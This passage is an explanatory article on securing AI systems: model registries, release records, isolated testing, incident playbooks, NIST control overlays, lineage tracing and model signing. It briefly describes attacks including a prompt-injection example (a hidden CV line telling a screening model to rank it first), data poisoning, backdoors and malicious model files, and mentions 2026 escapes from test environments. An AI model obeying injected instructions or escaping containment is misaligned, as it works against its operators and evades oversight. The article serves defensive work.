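# Model registries, isolated adversarial testing and incident response for AI systems

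## What do a model registry, a testing zone and an AI incident plan add to ordinary security?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers, called weights, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A fraud classifier may have a few thousand weights, while a large language model may have hundreds of billions. Training software adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. The weights then usually stay fixed, and the organisation runs the model on new inputs.

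*COSAiS Use Cases*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts such systems by use. Predictive AI learns from historical data to forecast or classify, as in credit underwriting or the screening of job applications. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound. AI agents take actions towards a goal with limited human supervision.

A security programme is the people, rules and tools an organisation uses to protect its computers and data. Its staff patch software, scan for malicious code, log activity, review changes, respond to break-ins and decide who may log in. They call these safeguards controls. An organisation that runs models can add three more measures. A model registry is a controlled record of what each model version is, where it came from, who approved it and where it runs. A testing zone is an environment, isolated from production and outside networks,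 where staff attack models or run them without their usual safeguards. An AI incident plan is a set of written procedures, called playbooks, for the ways a model can fail. Each playbook has triggers, steps and named decision-makers.

### How a model goes wrong

The most ordinary failure involves no attacker. Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, that can make a fixed model perform worse. Write the model as $f$, an input as $x$ and the correct answer as $y$. If inputs and answers at time $t$ follow a distribution $P_t(x,y)$, and $\ell$ scores how wrong an output is, then the model's expected error is

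$$R_t = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

The model $f$ carries no subscript $t$, because nobody has touched it. The error can still rise, since $P_t$ moves.

Suppose a bank's classifier catches 90% of card thefts but only 40% of frauds by fake merchants. When card theft makes up 90% of all fraud, the classifier catches 85% of the total. If criminals shift until the two kinds are equally common, it catches 65%, because the inputs have changed while the model's weights have stayed the same. The meaning of an input can also change. For example, a run of large online grocery orders might have looked suspicious in 2019 and normal a year later.

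In a behaviour change, by contrast, the system's outputs change because the model, its settings or its serving software changed, whether or not anyone announced it. For example, a company that rents a language model may find that it refuses requests it used to answer, because the supplier has updated it. Many practitioners call both problems "drift". *Critical AI Security Guidelines* (Abugharbia, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, defines drift monitoring as tracking performance to detect behavioural or data drift. The two problems need separate names because retraining may fix drift but does not address a supplier's unannounced update.

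Adversarial attacks are deliberate attempts to make a model err, leak or act wrongly. Four of them recur throughout the field:

- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that a trained model misreads it. A spammer swaps letters for lookalike symbols until the filter lets the message through.
- Data poisoning: the attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from or retrieves. A seller posts hundreds of fake reviews on a site whose review filter trains on them as genuine.
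- Model extraction: the attacker queries a model many times and uses the answers to build a copy. A competitor buys access to a pricing model and trains its own on the replies.
- Prompt injection: the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes. A job applicant adds a line in white type to a CV, telling the screening model to rank it first.

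One of these attacks can also make another easier. Someone who has a copy of a model can experiment on it in private until an evasion works, then use it on the original. Abugharbia and colleagues add that keeping a model secret may not help much where similar public models exist, because an attack developed on one model often works on another.

The terms for attacks on AI systems are still changing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a NIST draft, classifies attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the model's life and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST published the draft on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December. Its announcement (NIST, 2026) focuses on attacks against agents and mentions a new index for them, so the official terms for agents, the newest class of system, are the least settled.

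### Why ordinary controls miss these failures

A security analyst would see nothing unusual in how the system handles the CV with the hidden line. The file arrives through the public application form, and the malware scanner finds only text. The screening model opens the file with permissions its owner granted and writes a score to a database it is supposed to write to. The applicant has controlled the result even though no account was misused and no code changed.

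The other cases look just as innocent to the security team. The competitor who copies the pricing model is a paying customer with a valid key, and the volume of queries may be the only clue. The fake reviews come from registered accounts. Drift leaves no trace in a security log because it isn't a security event.

NIST heard similar concerns at a workshop on 14 May 2026, attended by more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and civil society. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports the workshop's finding that monitoring networks, devices and identities may not capture prompt injection, changed model behaviour or unauthorised actions by agents. Standard incident response steps may also be less effective. Cutting one machine off the network may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services, and investigators may be unable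 to reproduce an incident because an AI system can give different outputs under similar conditions.

Ordinary security controls are still useful for AI systems. An intruder who uses stolen credentials to replace a model file has committed an ordinary intrusion, and file integrity checks can catch it. Abugharbia and colleagues warn that attackers can put malicious code into the packaging in which people share models, which is a familiar malware problem. Ordinary controls protect the accounts, files and networks around a model, but they don't show whether its answers are still right.

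A single inspection before launch also can't supply that information permanently. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating. Drift is a simpler reason to do both, because a test passed in March is evidence about March's inputs, and later inputs may differ.

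### Three questions

With a registry, staff can tell which model is running. This requires recording more than the weights, because the prompt, settings, retrieval data, tools and filters also shape a modern system's behaviour. A release is all of these together, approved and deployed as one unit. If an organisation rents its model, the registry can hold only what the supplier discloses and what the organisation can observe.

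Staff use the testing zone to find out how the model behaves under attack. They need a separate place because the work involves hostile files, disabled safeguards and, with agents, software that may act on whatever it can reach. Several escapes from test environments in 2026 showed that separation is hard to achieve.

The incident plan specifies who may switch off a failing model, what evidence to save first, and which earlier release to restore.

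Each measure depends on the others. Suppose the bank's fraud losses double in a week. The analysts learn from the registry that the same release has run since March, which makes a change in the bank's own model a less likely cause. Records from the testing zone list the manipulations that lowered the classifier's scores, so the analysts know what to search for in the week's transactions. The playbook names the person who can order a rollback, a return to an earlier approved release. That person needs the registry to reliably identify the release to restore, and the test results to judge whether it is any safer.

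### NIST's control overlays

The main official statement on how AI-specific measures add to ordinary security is a twelve-page draft outline by NIST (2026), written for a workshop in January. It builds on Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. NIST has selected baseline sets of these controls for systems of low, moderate and high impact. The AI project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). An overlay is a further set of controls, tailored to one kind of technology or situation.

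NIST assumes that an organisation already has a risk management process, a security programme and the moderate baseline in place. In drafting, it maps the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy to controls in the catalogue, identifies the controls that the organisation should already have, and tailors the selected controls to the use in question. The outline covers only predictive AI and works through two settings: forecasting equipment failures from a company's own sensor data, and screening job candidates from CVs that anyone can submit. Both include models on the organisation's own premises and models hosted by a third party.

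Four of the controls show what tailoring amounts to in practice.

| Control | Ordinary requirement, in brief | What NIST's outline adds for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline configuration | Keep a current record of how the system is set up | Include machine-learning libraries, model architectures, data and pipeline settings, and model configuration files |
| Impact analysis | Examine a change before making it | Examine the effect on model behaviour too, since a minor configuration change can alter it significantly |
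| Vulnerability scanning | Scan at intervals the organisation sets | Scan at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk |
| Automated monitoring | Use tools to analyse events in near real time | Identify attempts at poisoning and evasion, and responses outside established limits |

The biggest claim, in the last row, is also the least explained. NIST describes what monitoring tools should achieve but gives no method for the difficult part, which is recognising a poisoned record or an evasive input.

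The outline covers eleven controls, five of which are already in the moderate baseline. NIST proposes new explanatory discussion for all eleven and also fills in a parameter for one, vulnerability scanning. It marks no changes to the wording of the requirements themselves. So far, the official additions are mostly advice on how to read existing rules when the system contains a model.

The outline names nearly fifty more controls as candidates but gives only their titles. Several bear directly on the three measures, including provenance, control of configuration changes, separate test environments and penetration testing. Neither list includes any control from the catalogue's incident response family or its control for an inventory of system components, the closest ordinary equivalent of a registry. NIST calls the list incomplete, and both controls may fall under the baseline it takes for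 granted. Even so, an organisation that followed the outline exactly would get new guidance on configuration and monitoring but almost none on what to do after an alarm.

The moderate baseline is also a demanding assumption, because a small firm that rents a chatbot may have nothing like it. NIST specifically asked reviewers about this assumption and said it intends to revisit it.

Progress has been slow. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target to the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June 2026, with final versions of all volumes in 2027 if resources allow. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed the January outline but no public draft. The volumes on generative AI and on agents come later in the planned order.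 The project is now called COSIS on that page. US agencies have written "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence" since an executive order of 29 September 2026, which keeps the existing legal definition (full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The overlays are voluntary.

### One programme or two?

NIST's design supports one side of a practical dispute over whether an organisation should extend its security programme to cover models or build a separate one.

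The case for extending existing security to AI starts from the fact that models run on ordinary servers, behind ordinary accounts. An attacker can use a stolen administrator's password no matter which department owns the model. NIST's use-case page makes this point, and adds that many organisations already have staff and procedures for applying and assessing the 800-53 controls. Abugharbia and colleagues put conventional controls in a single category so that organisations can bring AI into the security management system they already run. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, from the US research institute RAND, takes the same approach, with baseline controls for every system and further safeguards for each phase of a model's life. In its table, model integrity (which includes version control), adversarial testing and incident response all recur from design to operation.

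US policy also builds AI incident response on existing practice. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked NIST to add AI incident response to existing doctrine and to the work of existing response teams, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, takes its five phases from NIST's general guide to handling computer incidents, SP 800-61: preparation; detection and analysis; containment; eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity.

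The argument for separation rests on the failures that have no attacker. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, describes the current guide as guidance for cybersecurity incidents. A hiring model that has drifted into rejecting good candidates is not one. A security team may have no trigger for it, no authority over it and nobody who can judge whether the model's scores are sound. The people with that knowledge are usually the data scientists and the staff of the business unit concerned. NIST concedes a good part of this. Its report on the May workshop, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, warns that traditional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. The agency is considering a Part A of its guide for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and a possible Part B for misuse, malfunction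 and unintended actions. It has set no deadline for either. (The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has meanwhile published a response framework of its own.)

A clean split would be hard to maintain, though. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, sorts incidents into accidents, security incidents and misuse, but shows that these categories overlap. If a hosted model should have refused a harmful request and did not, the misuse also counts as a security incident. It is also unclear which of two teams should handle a fall in a model's accuracy, because in the first hours nobody knows whether the cause is drift, a supplier's update or an attack.

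A single programme with one place to report trouble is probably better than wholly separate programmes, which would duplicate the access controls and logs that both need. Its triggers would need to include bad outputs as well as intrusions, and its response team would need someone who understands the model. Merely adding the word "model" to existing procedures would leave nobody responsible for drift.

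### How many organisations have these measures?

There is much more advice about these measures than evidence of how many organisations have adopted them. The SANS guidelines, written by two dozen practitioners, recommend registries, regular adversarial testing and incident procedures, but give no figure for how many organisations have any of them. The May workshop produced a list of gaps, including the need for detailed records of deployed models, data sources and outside dependencies. But its participants chose to attend, so they may not be representative, and the list doesn't show how common each gap is or whether most organisations lack a measure or have it and run it badly. San José's template shows that a public body has written a plan, but not how many agencies have adopted or rehearsed it.

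This evidence does not show what percentage of organisations have each of the three measures. Survey answers would also depend heavily on how the questions were worded. An organisation might truthfully report that it has a model registry when it has only a spreadsheet that one engineer updates from memory, or an incident plan when it has only a paragraph on AI in a general policy. It would be more informative to ask whether staff can name the release now in production, when someone last tested it with attacks in an isolated environment, and whether the team has ever practised a rollback.

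## What must a model registry record, and how does a version reach production?

Staff can identify the release in production only if someone recorded it before deployment. An organisation may already list its models, but lists made for other purposes usually lack the necessary detail.

### Inventories, trackers, hubs and registries

An inventory of AI systems is a list for managers with one entry per use, such as "CV screening". Each entry has an owner and a risk rating, and it may stay the same when an engineer replaces the underlying model. An experiment tracker is software that logs every training run, including the many that lead nowhere. A public model hub is a website where people publish models for others to download. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the best-known hub, had 505,277 active language models in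 December 2025.

A model registry has a narrower scope, because it contains only versions that an organisation might deploy, is running or has retired. Writers don't always distinguish these terms. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) counts Hugging Face's hub as a registry. The hub stores versions, but it doesn't record who at a company approved a model or which of the company's services use it.

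In banking, the idea goes back at least to 2011, when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2011), a US bank supervisor, published guidance on model risk, known to bankers by the Federal Reserve's number, SR 11-7. The guidance told banks to keep information on models in use, in development "or recently retired", as quoted on a software vendor's page, CIMCON's *What is SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management?*. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026. It describes an inventory as common industry practice but sets no enforceable standard. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a bank's fraud classifier but not its generative customer chatbot.

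Registry software is meant for engineers, who use it to register and retrieve specific versions of a model. In MLflow, a widely used open-source tool, a team registers a model under a name and the software numbers it version 1. The next model registered under that name becomes version 2, and each version links to the training run that produced it. A manager can use an inventory to learn that the bank has a fraud model, while a deployment program can fetch version 7 of that model from the registry.

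### The model's record

Suppose an online furniture shop wants a language model to answer customers' questions about orders and returns. The team fine-tunes an existing model, training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The result is an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works only with one exact base model. The entries below are invented.

| Field | What it holds | The shop's entry |
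|---|---|---|
| Version | A number that nobody reuses | support-model 7 |
| File hashes | A fingerprint computed from each file's contents | One for the adapter, one for the base model |
| Parent model | The exact model that training started from | An open-weight base model, revision of 3 March |
| Data snapshot | A frozen copy of the training data | 41,200 support chats, frozen on 28 August |
| Code commit | The exact state of the training code | a17f3d |
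| Training settings | Learning rate, passes over the data, random seed, software environment | 3 passes, seed 11, software image 14 |
| Tokenizer | The component that splits text into the units the model reads | The base model's, unchanged |

The parent field must accept a list because a model may have several parents, as when engineers merge models by averaging their weights or train a small model to imitate larger ones. The data field needs a frozen copy because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, an outside source can change its cleaning rules or the meaning of a column without issuing a new version number. The registry records the tokenizer because a model will process text incorrectly if it has been split using a different vocabulary.

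Saving the container image, a packaged copy of the whole software environment, is safer than recording only the training framework's version, which leaves out nearly all of the packages a project depends on. Cesarano and Monperrus traced the dependencies of a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects. The projects declared 4,664 packages directly, and the full chain of dependencies came to 11,508.

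Engineers often shrink a finished model by storing its weights at lower precision, a step called quantisation. The smaller copy tends to keep the old name, although its outputs can differ. The copy should get its own version number, with the original recorded as its parent.

### The release's record

The release record covers the model and everything the organization has built around it. It should also include the test results and approval, because people test and approve the whole system.

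| Field | What it holds | The shop's entry for release 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The version number from the first record | support-model 7 |
| Prompt | The standing instructions | Prompt 31 |
| Decoding settings | How the software picks each word, including how much randomness it allows | Temperature 0.2, at most 400 tokens |
| Retrieval index | The searchable documents, and the embedding model that turns text into numbers for the search | Policy index of 5 October, embedder 3 |
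| Tools | Outside services the model can call, with its permissions | Order lookup, read-only |
| Filters | Checks on questions and replies | Filter set 12 |
| Test results | Scores, with the test set's version and the date | 571 of 600 reference questions correct |
| Known weaknesses | Failures that testers found and accepted | Sometimes applies the standard returns policy to made-to-order items |
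| Owner | The person who answers for the system | Head of customer support |
| Approver | Who allowed the release, and when | A data scientist from the pricing team, 6 October |
| Deployments | Where it ran, from when, with what share of traffic | Web chat: 5% from 7 October, all from 12 October |
| Retirement date | When it stopped, or when someone must review it | Review due 31 January |

A change to any of the first six rows makes a new release, because the test results apply only to the combination tested. The parts also depend on one another in ways that no software enforces. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of an operator who updates the embedding model but keeps the old index. The search still returns documents, but they are less relevant, and no error appears. A prompt can also fail without an error if it assumes a reply format that a new model no longer uses.

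Applied literally, this rule can produce more releases than an approver would read. A team that refreshes its policy documents every night, for example, would have a new release every day. One workable compromise is to approve the refresh procedure once. Software then numbers each night's index, reruns the reference questions and stops if the score falls. Changes to the model, prompt, embedder, tools or filters still go to a person for approval.

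### From registration to retirement

The training program should register the model as training finishes. It writes the record, copies the files to protected storage and assigns the next version number. It can also block registration if any field is empty. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of such mechanisms, including automatic gates that block a version if it lacks a verifiable origin or misses a safety threshold. Many of the studies describe designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them over long periods in production. The gates are a plausible design, but there is little evidence yet of how often they stop a bad release.

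Next, the team assembles the release and tests it as a whole, because filters can block or rewrite the model's replies. The record should include the pass threshold in force at the time. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that such decisions belong in a model's lineage, since a lower threshold can send a different candidate to production even when the data and code are the same.

Someone who did not build the release then decides whether to approve it. The Federal Reserve calls this kind of review "effective challenge" and says reviewers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. A reviewer whom the product manager can overrule lacks that standing. The guidance puts more weight on the rigour of the review than on reporting lines, which helps small firms, where the reviewer may be a colleague from another team. It also accepts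 that a firm may urgently need to use a model before validation is complete, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. The registry should record such a case as an exception with an end date, so that nobody later mistakes it for an ordinary approval.

The software has to enforce this. In MLflow, a team can give a version a tag such as "validation_status: approved", but the tag is only text. It shows that someone else approved the version only if the builder can't set it. Databricks' *Manage model lifecycle in Unity Catalog*, the documentation for a commercial registry built on MLflow, gives read-only access to production models as an example of such a restriction.

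The shop deploys release 23 in stages. It sends 5% of its chats to release 23 and the rest to release 22, compares complaints and corrections for a few days, and then raises release 23's share. Both releases are in production while the split lasts. Engineers can change the split through routing rules without touching any model file, so the registry needs an entry for each change to the split.

To retire a release, staff redirect its traffic, block access and write down the date. They keep the record because complaints and legal claims can arrive long afterwards. They also keep the files of at least one recent release that they could restore.

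### Fixed versions and movable labels

A version should never change once it has a number. If an engineer corrects even one file in version 7, the result is version 8. Otherwise two people can discuss "version 7" and mean different models, and the test results no longer describe the model that is running.

Production software needs a name that stays the same when the model changes. MLflow provides an alias, a "mutable, named reference" to a version. If the live service loads whichever version the alias "champion" points to, staff can deploy version 8 by pointing the alias to it, and undo this by pointing the alias back to the previous version. MLflow has also offered fixed stages (Staging, Production and Archived), and a version can be in only one at a time.

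An alias such as "champion" can move between model versions, so a log entry that reads "answered by champion" does not show which version answered. The service should log the version number the alias pointed to when it handled the request, and the registry should record who moved the alias and when. Moving a model's alias also does not change the prompt or the index, so moving it back can pair an old model with a new prompt that nobody tested with it. For language-model systems, the "production" alias should therefore point to a release that specifies the model, prompt and index versions together.

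### The record at three in the morning

At 3 a.m. on 13 October, an alarm wakes the shop's on-call engineer, who has never worked on the assistant. The assistant has been promising refunds on made-to-order sofas, which the shop doesn't refund.

She starts with the logs, where each bad reply is tagged "release 23". She learns from the registry that release 23 began taking all traffic the previous afternoon, and that release 22 handled most chats before that. Comparing the two records, she sees that both releases use support-model 7 with the same decoding settings, tools and filters, so a newly trained model isn't the cause. Release 23 does have a longer prompt, a new embedding model and a rebuilt policy index. The known weaknesses include this mistake with made-to-order items, which suggests that the change made an old fault more common.

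She has to restore release 22 as a whole. The two records show that it used embedder 2, so if she put back only the old index, as she first thought of doing, searches encoded by embedder 3 would not match it. The registry lists the release's files as still available and names the owner, who can authorise the restoration.

The registry doesn't record how many customers received the promise, so she has to search the chat logs. It also doesn't show whether someone tampered with a policy page, or whether the files now loaded match the approved ones. To verify the files, she has to check their hashes.

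Her search depended on the tag on each reply. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend tagging every response with the model, prompt, index, filters and settings that produced it. They report that mainstream serving software does not do this, so the shop would probably have to build the tagging itself. A release number on each reply is enough if the registry records the other details for that release.

### Why nobody can rebuild a training record

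With ordinary software, a team can sometimes fill in the record later. An engineer who suspects that a program came from a certain version of the source code can often rebuild it and compare the two files. If the build process is reproducible, identical files confirm the engineer's suspicion.

The same check fails for most large models. Computers store decimals with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double-precision arithmetic,

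$$(0.1+0.2)+0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, \qquad 0.1+(0.2+0.3) = 0.6.$$

Graphics processors add huge quantities of numbers in parallel, and the order varies with how the hardware schedules the work. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that these tiny differences compound over millions of training steps, so that two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights. If the shop lost its record and guessed that it had used the August chats with seed 11, it could train again, but the new file would differ from the old one even if the guess were right. (A small classifier trained on a single processor with a fixed seed may well come out identical.)

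The record therefore has to be made during training. *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team in Shenzhen did this while adapting the DeepSeek-V4 language models. Their pipeline has five stages: further pre-training, fine-tuning, file format conversion, deployment and evaluation. When each stage ends, its software writes a file with the actual paths, main settings and inputs. One copy stays beside the model and another goes to a central registry. The team never identifies a model by the name of its web service, because several versions can run under the same name.

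The team also grades each link in the chain as exact if the later stage read the earlier stage's file directly, or as weaker if the team only matched the path where one stage saved a model to the path where the next one loaded it. For older runs, staff register whatever configuration files and saved models survive, and mark a link as missing if there is too little evidence for it. This is one team's account of its own system, but the grading is worth copying because investigators can work better with a link marked missing than with a guess recorded as fact. The chain is still weak at the end, because evaluation runs normally even if nobody supplies the deployment file, and the resulting score then has no automatic link to particular weights.

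### How often can people trace a model's origins?

Lineage is most valuable when the data or models that a model was built from turn out to be bad. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a set of five billion image-text pairs used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. It recommended that, where feasible, models trained on the data no longer be distributed. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that no software connected the dataset to the models descended from it, so nobody could list them all.

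Ajibode and colleagues asked practitioners how well they can trace such connections. Between 15 April and 15 May 2026 they emailed people who publish models on Hugging Face and developers on GitHub whose applications use those models. They drew part of the sample at random and then added people who had been active in the previous six months. Fifty publishers and 95 developers answered.

Only 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of users had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. (Neither figure matches a whole number of people out of 50 or 95, so some respondents must have skipped the question.) The obstacles they reported were these:

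| Obstacle to tracing lineage | Producers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across platforms | 54% | 42% |
| Base model not documented | 40% | 45% |
| Overlapping adaptations, hard to disentangle | 36% | 24% |
| Models not clearly linked to their parents | 36% | 22% |
| No standard format for lineage | 34% | 27% |
| Inconsistent naming | 26% | 23% |

A standard naming convention was the only remedy in both groups' top three, although about a quarter of each group cited inconsistent naming as an obstacle. Producers also wanted mandatory version numbers that show what kind of change a new version contains. One producer hoped that clear names would let them "stop bugging my coworkers" about where the latest weights were.

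Some of the missing information exists, but where users may not expect it. About two-thirds of producers put training settings in a general README file, while 42% of users look for them in a configuration file. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 16 of the 20 kinds of information surveyed. Other information was never written down, and 64% of producers said time pressure always or often kept them from documenting a model fully. When producers or users suspect a flaw in a parent model, they rely more on testing their own model's behaviour than on tracing model lineage.

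Only about 7% of the producers and 5% of the users contacted replied to the survey, their answers are self-reported, and companies with private models may do better or worse. Ajibode and colleagues attribute the low tracing rate to poor documentation rather than lack of interest. The table fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, and 11.6% of users said they do no lineage checks. Either way, a company that downloads a base model should copy the model's page, licence and stated parents into its own registry the same day, and write "unknown" where the publisher gives no information.

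### What a buyer can record and pin

Much of the first record stays empty for a rented model, because the supplier keeps the weights and usually the data, code and training settings. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that a bank may not receive these from a vendor, but still expects the bank to learn what it can about the model's design and performance, validate the product and monitor its results.

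The buyer can fill in most of the release record. It controls the prompt, the filters it adds, its own document index and the permissions of its tools. It can also log the exact model name in each request, any version identifier that comes back, the decoding settings and the date. It can copy the notice period for changes and the model's planned withdrawal date from the supplier's contract. It should also save the scores from its own tests of the model on a reference set, a fixed group of questions with known answers, because they are the only evidence it fully controls of how the model behaved when the approver accepted it.

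Pinning means fixing a dependency to one exact version so that it can't change unnoticed. Cesarano and Monperrus are pessimistic about pinning rented models. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and they write that customers couldn't select the earlier version. They treat this as the general condition of rented models, but one case can't establish that. Buyers should check each supplier's terms and, if dated versions are available, name one in every request and avoid any label that means "latest".

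Even then, the pin depends on the supplier honoring it. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, enforcing it would require either a neutral registry whose history the supplier can't rewrite or a local copy of the model. A company can keep a local copy if it downloads open weights, but not if it rents a closed model. With a rented model, changes in the supplier's serving software may also alter outputs even if the weights stay the same.

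Withdrawal is harder still to handle, because once the supplier switches off a model, the team cannot roll back to any earlier release built on it, however complete that release's record. Before the switch-off date, the registry should mark those releases as unavailable, and the team should have a replacement tested and approved.

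## How can anyone check that the model running is the one approved?

The furniture shop's on-call engineer had to compare the hashes of the files on the server with those in the registry. The comparison catches a damaged download or a careless overwrite. It fails against an intruder who can write to the registry and replace both a model and its recorded hash. If the shop signs its models, the intruder also needs the signing key.

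### Signing a model, step by step

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one weight in a model file changes the number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same number. The holder of a private key can create a digital signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for signing models, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains. With OMS and a log, the shop's model would go through five steps:

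1. The training program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the adapter, the base model, the tokenizer and the configuration.
2. It writes each file's path and hash into a list, called the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key and saves the signature as a separate file, which leaves the model files as they were.
4. It enters the signature in a log that people can add to but can't edit.
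5. Before the server loads the model, it recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. It should refuse to start if a file differs, is missing or isn't on the list.

With $F_1,\dots,F_n$ for the files and $H$ for the hash function, the signer produces

$$M=\{(\text{path}_1,H(F_1)),\dots,(\text{path}_n,H(F_n))\},\qquad \sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_{\text{private key}}(M).$$

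One signature $\sigma$ therefore covers the whole set, so swapping the tokenizer invalidates it even if the weights are unchanged. The shop could add its prompt and policy index to the same manifest, so that the signature covers the release as well as the model.

The format works with a company's own certificates, with bare keys, or with Sigstore, an open-source signing service that removes the need to guard a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains the procedure. The training job proves its identity with a token from a login provider and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The certificate and signature go into Sigstore's log, and a proof of the entry travels with the model, so buyers can still check the signature after the certificate expires. The company can also watch the log for unfamiliar signatures in its name.

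Whoever verifies the model must specify whose signature to expect. Otherwise an attacker can sign a bad model under their own name, and the signature will be valid.

NVIDIA already signs every model version in its NGC catalogue with OMS, and OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle hub that signs models as their authors upload them. The tools are still young, and the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) lists the software as alpha.

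### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the model is safe, accurate or free of backdoors (hidden behaviours that a chosen trigger sets off). *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models. If someone like that corrupts a model before the company signs it, the signature will still be valid.

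Other kinds of evidence cover a model's origin and components. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where a file came from, such as the source code and build process used to produce it. A bill of materials lists a model's components, including parent models, datasets and licences. CycloneDX and SPDX are common formats for bills of materials.

| Evidence | What it shows if the check passes | What may still be wrong |
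|---|---|---|
| Recorded hash | The file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash | The file was already bad |
| OMS signature | The expected signer released these files together | The signer made a mistake, acted maliciously or lost control of the key |
| Entry in Sigstore's log | The signature is on record, where the company can find it | Nobody at the company reads the log |
| Provenance attestation | A named build process produced the file | An attacker controlled that process |
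| Bill of materials | The publisher claims that these are the components | The claim is false or incomplete |

Relying on the first row alone is defensible on most days. Nesbitt's *Signing is for the bad days* (2026), an essay on ordinary software packages, concedes that a signature adds little visible benefit until somebody breaks into a build server or swaps a file on a mirror.

A bill of materials is useful because software can act on it. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a server cluster that read a model's bill of materials and refused the model because of its licence, even though the signature was valid. However, Sharif points out in an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force that the CycloneDX and SPDX formats record lineage without any cryptographic means of verifying it. Signing the bill of materials would show who made the claim, but not whether it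 is true.

An organisation that has the weights can test one of the claims. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes software that estimates whether two models share an origin. It first compares their architectures. If the result is inconclusive, it compares the weights, including the geometry of the numbers that represent each token, which survives fine-tuning. The first stage may be wrong when it classes two models with identical specifications as related, because, as the same article warns, a configuration file can't show whether one model's weights were copied from another's.

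### How attackers have used hubs and registries

Some model files can run code when opened. Python's pickle format saves an object together with instructions for rebuilding it, and a computer that opens the file carries them out. In February 2024, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A signature offers little protection, because the person who uploads such a file can also sign it. A format that stores only numbers and descriptions is a better control. Hugging Face developed one, safetensors, in 2022, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) notes that it became the default alternative to pickle the following year. Staff who must open a pickle file can do so on an isolated machine that holds no passwords.

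If a hub frees the name of a deleted account, a stranger can register it and upload a different model at the old address. Every program that still downloads from that address then fetches the stranger's file. The case documented in Gan and Ghodsi's paper involves datasets. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could buy an expired web domain and change the training data that a published dataset still linked to. Users can avoid both problems by requesting an exact revision by its hash and keeping a local copy. Checking for the original publisher's signature also works, provided that the signing identity doesn't depend on the abandoned name.

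An attacker may target the software that builds, stores or signs the files. A flaw that gives him write access to a registry lets him move the "production" alias or replace a file, so the signing key and the list of approved hashes should be kept outside the registry. He can also use stolen publishing rights to release a malicious version. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how, in early 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency in the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to language models, to publish a version that stole cloud credentials. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that a package registry's own signature wouldn't expose this kind of attack, because a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Short-lived credentials reduce the opportunity, but an attacker who controls the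 build workflow can use those too.

Signing services have bugs too. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports a vulnerability in Sigstore through which one stolen identity token gave permanent signing access, which short-lived certificates are supposed to prevent. Organisations therefore have to patch signing software as promptly as other software and have someone read the log.

### Verification when the model loads

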